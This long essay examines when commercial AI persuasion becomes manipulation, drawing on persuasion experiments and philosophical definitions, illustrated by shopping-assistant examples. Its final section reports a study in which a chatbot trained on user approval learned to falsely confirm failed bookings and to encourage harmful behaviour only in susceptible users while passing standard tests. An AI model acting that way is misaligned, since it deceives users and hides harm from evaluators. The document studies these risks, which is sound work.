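A traveller who has never heard of the €40 policy cannot buy it. Somebody has to pay to tell her about it, and the insurer that sells it has the best reason to do so. A ban on insurance advertising would protect the companies she already knows, perhaps including the one that charges €60.

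Personalisation can save her time as well. Suppose a site lists 200 policies and she needs a minute to judge each one. If the order is random, she will take about 100 minutes on average to reach the policy that suits her best. If the site knows enough about her trip to put that policy among the first ten, she needs ten minutes at most. Critics such as Calo and Acemoglu accept that this can happen.

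Advertisements also pay for services that users get free. Suppose a chatbot costs €3 a month per user to run. Someone who values it at €2 a month would not buy it at that price. If advertisers cover the cost, she gains €2 a month, minus the harm the advertisements do her through annoyance and bad purchases. Critics and defenders disagree about how large that harm is.

Defenders of this view expect little manipulation because buyers know what advertisers want. *Not so gullible after all*, a post on the language blog Language Log, outlines the argument of the late Jack Calfee, a free-market economist who considered the vulnerable consumer a myth and wanted governments to regulate advertising as little as possible. The post agrees that awareness must give people some protection, but describes the belief that advertising fools everyone except oneself as a delusion.

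In Rathenau Instituut's *What does manipulative AI mean for consumers?*, Dries Cuijpers, an official at the Dutch consumer authority, says he does not consider a green purchase button misleading, although it nudges people to click. But he adds that some techniques are effective even on people who know how they work.

### Mercier on why people are hard to fool

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, including those by advertisers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he argued that people would have evolved to stop listening to others if listening had done them more harm than good on average. Since people rely on what others tell them for almost everything, he reasons, they must be fairly good at distinguishing useful messages from harmful ones. Mercier calls the mechanisms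 that let them do this "open vigilance". People check a claim against what they already believe, consider whether they can trust its source, and change their minds when they hear a good argument.

In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier argues that people become more stubborn when something disrupts their more sophisticated thinking. Some psychologists have concluded the opposite, that distracted people believe almost anything. Of about 4,400 American prisoners in the Korean War, only 23 chose to go to China after their supposed brainwashing, and Mercier thinks probably none was a genuine convert. He also points out that the cinema experiments that made subliminal advertising famous never took place.

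If Mercier is right, a firm that waits for a customer's weak moment, as Calo feared, may find her harder to convince. But a firm does not always need to convince customers to profit from them. Someone may buy chocolate on impulse at the till without believing anything false about it, or keep paying for a subscription because she forgot to cancel it.

Mercier also doubts that advertising sells very much. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, he cites a study of television advertising in which companies that doubled their advertising budgets raised sales by 1% on average. At that rate, a company with sales of €100 million and an advertising budget of €2 million would spend another €2 million to sell another €1 million of goods.

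When advertisements do work, buyers may have little at stake. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes Mercier's observation that many brands of toothpaste, soda and milk are virtually identical. Shoppers lose little by letting an appealing advertisement decide between them, while the company may gain a great deal. The reviewer replies that this also gives companies an opportunity to manipulate people. The booking site has such an opportunity when it shows a traveller two policies with identical cover, one of which costs €20 more, because the traveller might reasonably take whichever comes first.

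### Whether targeting makes persuasion stronger

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he saw no reason to worry about AI persuasion, mainly because people have so little attention to spare. If AI did make arguments more persuasive, he expected the gain to come from tailoring them to each person.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much personalisation adds to persuasion. In three experiments with a total of 76,977 UK adults, one of 19 language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In some versions, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the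 reasons for it. In others, they also used details such as age and party to train the model or select its replies. Overall, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, most scholars accept that targeting makes messages more persuasive. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles did significantly better than unmatched ones. They suggest that the findings may conflict partly because researchers define and carry out personalisation differently.

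The small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found may not hold in commerce. Their models had people's opinions and demographic details, but no record of what those people had bought or almost bought, and no control over when to approach them. A shop's targeting may also work mainly by finding the few people who already want a tent rather than by changing minds, and defenders would call that a service.

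### Facts as the means of persuasion

Factual content had a much larger effect than personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as reframing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

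Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) offer similar evidence from an experiment in which chatbots argued for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American part, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The model became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

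These results help the defenders because rational persuasion works by giving reasons and evidence, and people who knew that a machine was trying to win them over responded most to facts. Critics could say that the chatbots had bypassed people's judgement if they had succeeded by frightening or flattering them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes another experiment, in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased, so they seem to have taken its motives into account.

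### More persuasive but less accurate

However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. On average, models made fewer than six such claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues also found inaccuracies, even though they had told their chatbots to be truthful.

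The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. An honest seller might therefore persuade people as well as a dishonest one. But a firm that trains its system only to raise sales does nothing to keep it accurate, and customers may not notice the errors.

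In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against human persuaders, including champion debaters, and the models won. The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could supply, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The study also found that people are bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

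This is a problem for Mercier's theory, which would predict better detection. Checking claims against existing beliefs may protect people from absurd ones, but it does little against an unfamiliar statistic about housing.

The finding also leaves open why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Both explanations are compatible with rational persuasion. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, a possibility that the 2026 experiments could not rule out. Akbulut and colleagues call persuasion rational only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, so being persuaded by the length of a list would not qualify, because the listener has not scrutinised the claims on it.

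### From political opinions to purchases

Results about politics may not carry over to shopping. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that AI manipulation differed between public policy, finance and health. They therefore recommend testing for manipulation in each setting where people will use the system.

Some differences between politics and shopping favour the defenders. Shoppers have more reason to be careful, because a bad purchase costs them money, while a mistaken opinion about housing policy doesn't directly affect most people. The experimenters also paid participants to take part, whereas few shoppers would spend nine minutes debating with an advertisement. However, someone who asks a shopping assistant for advice has chosen to listen.

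Shoppers may also be easier to persuade because they often have no prior commitment. The 3.9-point shift among Trump voters was less than half the 8.34-point shift that the simplest instruction produced on policy issues. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, but people probably hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about most policy issues. Many travellers have no view about which of two insurance policies is better.

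Buying something also requires action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could combine facts with emotional appeals, requests for gradually increasing commitment and other techniques. Signing a petition is free, so the result may not hold for purchases. Still, it weakens the case that a chatbot would sell things mainly by informing people.

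Donations are closer to purchases because they cost money. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI model gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers. The model was instructed to give facts about what donations achieve, so information can move people to spend at least small sums. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading matters less to a seller than to a campaign trying to change votes at a distant election, because the seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays.

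### What the defenders concede

The defence does not cover fraud, because a buyer who has been lied to about a product has not agreed to buy what she will actually get. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier says only that people resist manipulation much better than most of us think, not that they are immune to fraud. He begins his book with the day a stranger posing as a doctor persuaded him to hand over €20. Once he had accepted that the man was a doctor, it made sense to trust him with the money.

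Defenders of commercial influence assume that buyers know when someone is selling to them. Hidden sponsorship fails this standard, because a buyer cannot make allowances for a sales pitch that she mistakes for neutral advice. The defence does not cover the exploitation of children either, because a small child may not understand that a friendly character in a game is there to sell her something.

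The concession about hidden sponsorship could apply to much of ordinary commerce. A traveller knows that a booking site is a business, but she may not know that it earns €12 from one policy and €2 from the other. Many everyday recommendations fall outside the defence if she needs to know about the commissions to judge the site's advice, but very few do if she only needs to know that the site makes money somehow.

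## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Whether a booking site manipulates travellers by not disclosing its commissions depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute. In 2025, Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book-length theory of manipulation, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue made up of their articles for September 2026.

One example helps in comparing the main tests. A woman who wears glasses asks a shop's AI assistant for headphones to use on the train. The assistant always recommends the same €90 pair, but it can do so in six ways:

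- It compares the pair honestly with a €60 rival, and mentions that people with glasses often find the €90 pair tight.
- It shows the pair under a clear "sponsored" label, because the manufacturer has paid.
- It shows the pair because the manufacturer has paid, but without a label.
- It says there are "two left" when the warehouse is full.
- It has inferred from her late-night messages that she is lonely, and tells her she will never feel alone with these on.
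- It lists the pair's merits, all of them real, and leaves out the tight fit.

### Coercion, deception and nudges

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She could argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so the team would earn more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the team understands what she wants and can refuse. If she threatens their jobs, she may be coercing them, because she leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulated people often don't know why they acted as they did, unlike people who give in to a threat. The headphone assistant never coerces the woman, since she can always close the page.

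Deception means causing false beliefs. The manager would deceive her team if she threatened to sack them when she had no authority to. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, but point out that a manipulator can also use the truth, for example, during an unrelated argument, by mentioning something a partner already feels guilty about.

A nudge is a way of arranging options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, and defenders of nudges point out that something has to go at eye level. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded underground train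 are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes.

Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. They think nutrition labels are clearly not manipulative, but they are less sure about Minnesota's message to its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes. The figure was true, but the state may have hidden its purpose in publishing it.

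### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation in general as hidden influence. A manipulator influences someone without her knowledge, or keeps her from becoming aware of the influence by violating assumptions she can usually rely on.

Susser and colleagues defend this definition with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, his friends parade martinis in front of him until he gives in. In the other, they share articles online about how fattening alcohol is, knowing he will see them but not telling him why they are sharing them, and he stays sober. Although the secret campaign leads to the better decision, it is the only one of the two that would make him feel manipulated if he found out. Susser and colleagues conclude that people can take an influence into account when they know about it, so the decision remains theirs. Defenders of advertising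 rely on the same idea when they argue that buyers know what advertisers want.

The definition has to specify what must be hidden, because nobody knows everything that affects her choices. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, covering cases where a person is unaware of the attempt to influence her, how it works, or its effect on her decision. Much ordinary advertising probably has effects its audience doesn't notice. Sunstein similarly asked whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets would also have to disclose the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it wouldn't, because smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people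 would drink instead of smoking.

The standard counterexample is the guilt trip. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, but most people would call this manipulative.

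Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. They would say that Mike coerced Janice if she could not resist his guilt trip, and that otherwise she simply acted on bad reasons. This is consistent, but calling an anxious father's pressure "coercion" stretches the word a long way. Franklin and colleagues treat hiddenness as a good indicator of manipulation that can fail in cases of emotional pressure, which seems sensible.

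### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to adjusting a person's psychological levers, which are her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and the ones she attends to should be relevant to her decision. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person away from these ideals. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept.

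This account's main advantage is that it explains how a person can manipulate without lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs. The layoffs have nothing to do with the holidays, but the anxiety makes her easier to bully. In another, a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that it spends most of the money on salaries and other overheads.

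Noggle judges these cases by the manipulator's own standards, so a salesman who sincerely believes that headphones cure loneliness is mistaken but not manipulative when he says so. The guilt trip in Barnhill's story is an awkward case for this view. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his standards her guilt is appropriate and he has not manipulated her. Barnhill avoids this result by asking whether the influence makes someone fall short of the ideals in ways that typically go against their self-interest.

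The friends who parade martinis give the drinker a desire he would be better off without, which Noggle would call manipulation. Susser and colleagues would disagree, because the drinker knows what his friends are doing and makes the final choice himself.

### Open pressure

Nagging is a hard case for both definitions. When a teenager pesters a parent for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager wants and need not believe anything false.

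Some philosophers therefore treat pressure that falls short of coercion as a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with him. But not all manipulation works through pressure. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to trick Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful.

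Defining manipulation as "either trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. In his 2025 book, Noggle argues that both induce mistakes. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her better judgement, as when the parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. Cohen has questioned whether pressure always induces a mistake. For example, the patient might reasonably decide that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking a drug he has doubts about, in which case it is hard to say what mistake he has made.

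### Indifference to good reasons

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence in which the manipulator pursues a goal and chooses a method because it works, rather than to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk used to call such influence "careless" but now calls it "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

Klenk's definition can cover guilt trips as well as tricks, since someone may choose either without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason. It also suits automated systems, because it doesn't depend on what anybody intended. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos to achieve a goal without checking whether they give the viewer any reason to watch.

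It is hard to classify someone who offers excellent reasons purely because they persuade. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) questions the common view that manipulators must bypass or subvert reason. Klenk discusses Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this is the best way to win, and considers her manipulative. A chatbot would be in the same position if its developers trained it to win people over and it supplied facts because they turned out to work. Many people would hesitate to call it manipulative if the facts were true and relevant, since the listener would get just what an honest adviser would have given her.

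Klenk's definition may also include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges the view that all non-rational influence is manipulative with the example of dressing up for an interview, where one smart outfit is little evidence of what an applicant is like from day to day. The example is a problem for Klenk's definition too, because few applicants choose a suit in order to reveal reasons. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

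### Too little room for reflection

Under Sunstein's definition, which Susser and colleagues quote, manipulation is a matter of degree. An influence is manipulative "to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, an influence can be manipulative whether or not it is hidden. A salesman who shouts at a customer to decide now leaves her little room to think, even though she can tell exactly what he is doing.

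The weak point in Sunstein's definition is the word "sufficiently". Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. Susser and colleagues object that if the influence was justified, the kidnapper must have had as much chance to reflect as he was due, so by Sunstein's definition nobody manipulated him. This objection works only if "sufficient" means morally sufficient. Sunstein could say it means enough for the person to make a considered choice, and that it is sometimes right to deny a kidnapper that. But he would still have to say how much reflection a considered choice needs, and people make most purchases with little reflection.

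### The headphones under each test

The table shows whether each headphone recommendation would count as manipulation under the philosophers' definitions. They do not discuss headphones, but the answers follow fairly clearly from their definitions.

| Recommendation | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest comparison | No | No | Only if the assistant uses it purely because it sells | No |
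| Labelled sponsorship | No, if she notices the label | No | Probably, if payment alone explains it | No |
| Unlabelled sponsorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| False "two left" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal to loneliness | Only if she doesn't see what it is doing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True but selective list | Only if she expects a full account | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The false "two left" claim counts as manipulation on every test. It gives the user a false belief, and the pressure to act quickly discourages her from checking it. The unlabelled sponsorship comes close, because a user who asks for advice normally assumes the answer depends on the product's merits.

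The tests give different results for the appeal to loneliness. If she recognizes it as sales talk and buys the headphones anyway, she has acted on a bad reason, but she hasn't been manipulated under Susser and colleagues' definition. Under Noggle's definition she has, because the assistant, like Jack with Jill, brings up a painful feeling that has little to do with which headphones are best.

The selective list is the hardest case, since nearly all advertising is selective. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, but admits there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant. Here relevance is fairly easy to judge, because the woman wears glasses and the pair is often tight on people who do. If the assistant had no way of knowing about her glasses, the same list might be ordinary salesmanship.

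An outsider could usually judge the honest comparison by reading it. To apply Klenk's definition, they would also need to know why the assistant produced it, which may require finding out what the shop trained the assistant to achieve.

Some philosophers doubt that any single test could settle all such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has and how strongly it has them. These features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. On this view, the false "two left" is a clear case of manipulation, the selective list is a borderline one, and there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

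### Process harm and outcome harm

The tests so far concern how an influence works, not whether it leaves the user worse off. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by getting round someone's judgement, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting belief or choice is bad for the person. In their view, all manipulation involves process harm. The woman suffers process harm from the false "two left" even if she ignores it, but outcome harm only if she buys the headphones and would have been better off without them.

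*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats the threat to people's autonomy as deeper than any loss of money. Others might care more about the money, especially if someone lost their savings.

A test based only on harm would excuse the false claim that only two pairs of headphones were left whenever the headphones turned out to suit the buyer. It might also condemn the honest comparison if she read about the tight fit, bought the pair anyway and regretted it. A test based only on method would condemn the false claim and accept the honest comparison, but it would not distinguish between a trick that costs someone €5 and one that costs her a house.

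Few philosophers defend a test based on harm alone, because manipulation can leave people no worse off. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan gives the example of Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it. She says no harm is done, yet Tom has plainly manipulated them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions organ donation, where making people donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations. This might be a beneficial manipulation, although one could argue that it still harms people by overriding their deliberation.

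Harm is also difficult to measure because it depends on what the outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Suppose that, without any assistant, the woman would have spent €110 on headphones no better than the €90 pair. The unlabelled sponsorship then saves her €20. But if an honest assistant would have led her to a €60 pair that suited her just as well, the sponsorship costs her €30. A shop's claim that its assistant saves customers money and a critic's claim that it overcharges them could therefore both be true.

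Comparing a user before and after she used a system doesn't show whether it manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good for them, such as becoming better informed by reading the news.

In experiments, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model used manipulative techniques, both when they told it to use them and when they gave it only a hidden goal. They separately measured how much participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that manipulates less often has less influence, or that a very influential model must be manipulating.

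Their second measure is only a rough substitute for outcome harm. People may change their minds because of good arguments as well as tricks, so the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy". They also could not ethically seriously harm participants, so the experiments don't show how much damage similar conversations would do outside the laboratory.

### What makes an advantage improper

Every profitable sale gives the seller some advantage, so critics who accuse firms of taking improper advantage need to say what makes it improper. The advantage could be improper because of the method, the user's loss, or a breach of the trust the system encouraged.

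*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to object to manipulation as a method. Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant's principle of respect for persons, can object that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Welfarists, who care about how well people's lives go, can object that it replaces a person's choice with that of outsiders, who probably know less about her situation. The welfarist argument needs adjusting for commercial AI. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the platform knows better than the user which products are bad, but its choice is worse for her because it seeks revenue.

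However, judging influence by its method alone would condemn too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks that soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation. He denies that manipulation is typically bad. A shop assistant who jokes with a nervous customer before fitting a hearing aid may be manipulating him in this sense, but hardly anyone would object.

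The user's loss is a more obvious reason to complain, but somebody has to decide what counts as a loss. Sarah Skwire raised this problem in a comment on Akerlof and Shiller's *Phishing for Phools*. She suggested that the book calls sales practices manipulative because they lead customers to make choices that Akerlof and Shiller consider irrational. Someone who pays €30 more for headphones because she likes the colour may not think she has lost anything. A loss is easier to establish when two products are identical in every way the buyer cares about, as with the booking site's two insurance policies. Even there, the insurance buyer's €20 loss is evidence only that she chose badly, and she might have done so without the site's influence.

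Breach of trust explains more of the commercial cases. Greenspan argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of a relationship, and these terms vary. Bluffing is part of poker, but a financial adviser who bluffs his client betrays her. Gorin, whom Klenk quotes, describes a "transparency norm" against hiding your intentions from someone when they are relevant to that person's own intentions or interests. In the headphones example, the product, the price and the manufacturer's payment are the same with or without the label, but without it the woman mistakes a paid placement for advice.

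On this view, a booking site that presents a policy as "recommended for you" should tell the traveller about the commissions. She would reasonably assume that the site chose the policy on its merits, and a €12 commission is relevant to whether she should believe that. The same duty doesn't apply to an insurer's banner advertisement, which isn't presented as neutral.

The same reasoning applies to Ramge's examples. The dating site that sells places in its ranking breaches its users' trust, and so does the health app that raises a false alarm. The self-driving taxi breaches its passenger's trust if the route past the electronics shop takes longer or costs more than he would expect. If the route is just as good for him, the case for calling it a breach is weaker, although he might still object to the hidden purpose.

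One problem with this standard is that firms can influence what people expect. A shop might state in its terms and conditions that payments may affect recommendations, while its assistant still talks like a helpful friend. The standard should therefore depend on what an ordinary user would understand from the whole conversation. Otherwise a firm would not count as breaching trust if it had published a warning that hardly anybody reads.

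Trust is less useful for explaining what is wrong with the appeal to loneliness, because the woman may know that the assistant belongs to a shop and expect nothing better from it. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes an independent right, such as a right not to be deceived. A defender of the shop could ask which right the assistant had infringed, since it had made a sales pitch to an adult who was free to ignore it. The best answer is probably that it used private messages, which she had written for another purpose, to find her weaknesses. If she had told the assistant that she was lonely and asked what might help, a suggestion to listen to music could have been good advice.

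## How commercial manipulation differs from malicious misuse

Malicious misuse is intentional by definition, but commercial manipulation doesn't have to be. In the headphones example, the shop may have told its assistant to play on the woman's loneliness, or the assistant may have learned to do so from sales records. If the assistant learned it without being told, whether it manipulated her depends on whether manipulation requires intent.

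### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe the possible definitions of manipulation using four features: an incentive to influence people, an intent to do so, covertness and harm.

Incentive and intent separate commercial manipulation from malicious misuse better than covertness and harm do. A fraudster uses an AI system for his own aim, whereas a shop's AI assistant may have no aim beyond raising the sales figure that the shop trained it to raise. Covertness and harm are less useful because they can be present in both cases. A shop that leaves off the "sponsored" label hides its purpose, as a fraudster does, and either can cost people money.

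A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, its rewards and the relevant facts about the world, with arrows running from causes to effects. If a chain of arrows leads from a decision to a reward through the user's mood, the system has an incentive to influence that mood.

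In an invented example, a video app can offer a user either a calm video or an alarming one. She has a 60% chance of watching the calm video and a 50% chance of watching the alarming one. But the alarming video's title makes her anxious, which raises the chance she will watch something tomorrow from 50% to 80%.

| What the firm rewards | Calm video | Alarming video |
|---|---:|---:|
| Viewing today | 0.6 | 0.5 |
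| Viewing today and tomorrow | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |

If the firm rewards the app only for today's viewing, the calm video scores higher. If the reward covers both days, the diagram contains a chain from the title to the user's anxiety, then to tomorrow's viewing, and then to the reward. The alarming video now scores higher, although nobody at the firm decided to make anyone anxious. The designers could remove this incentive by changing the reward or limiting what the app can show.

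A chain in the diagram shows only that influencing users would help the system achieve its objective. The system may never learn this, because it has too little data or training. The influence also isn't necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe. Outsiders may also be unable to draw the diagram, since firms rarely reveal how their recommender systems work.

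Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They do not mean that it has a mind. One possible test is to change the effect of an action and see whether the system adapts. If shoppers stopped responding to a false claim that only two items were left, and the assistant switched to another false claim that worked, the claims' effect on shoppers would help explain the assistant's behaviour. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for their systems whether or not those systems have intent.

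### Manipulation without a manipulator

In *Manipulative Machines*, the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson defend an "intention-free" view of manipulation. They explain the main difficulty with this view in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*. If manipulation is any influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making, an algorithm can manipulate people without intending anything. But this definition covers too much. In their example, someone triggers a sudden desire in a man, Daniel, to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making but does not manipulate him. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that they can revise the view to exclude Daniel's case and still include algorithms.

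The way AI systems learn suggests one possible revision. Someone who affected Daniel by accident would have behaved the same way if he had felt nothing. But the video app shows alarming titles because anxious users watch more, and it would stop if they didn't. The effect on users therefore explains the app's behaviour, even though nobody intended that effect. Klenk's test also doesn't require an intention to manipulate.

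When a shop's AI assistant appeals to customers' loneliness, the shop earns money from the appeal, and further training on sales will preserve it for as long as it works. This makes it different from ordinary bad design, even if nobody intended to manipulate customers. A confusing road sign may send drivers the wrong way without manipulating them, but the council that put it up gains nothing from lost drivers and has every reason to replace it.

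*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* offers another reply by separating manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. On this account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it, and technology can make such injustices possible. The woman's purchase could then count as manipulated even if nobody acted manipulatively towards her. But critics and defenders of the shop would still have to agree on what makes its use of her private messages unjust.

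The sceptic has a stronger case about blame. A shop that doesn't know its assistant has learned to exploit lonely people is less blameworthy than one that told its assistant to do so, though the first shop may still be at fault for not checking.

### Chatbots that learned from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on unintended manipulation, though the models in it are now old. The experiment tested what a chatbot learns when its developers reward it for users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, most of them played by the same kind of model, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more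 of what users liked and less of what they disliked, and repeated the process. The 128,000 starting situations covered therapy-style conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but users could not see this. They tended to respond badly when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had gone through. It also learned to discourage them from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

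In the therapy-style conversations, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all of them approved of encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information did not describe the 2% as gullible.

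Such targeting is hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, a tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user (0.98^50). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target these users.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking conversations, but the trained model learned to steer people away from booking instead.

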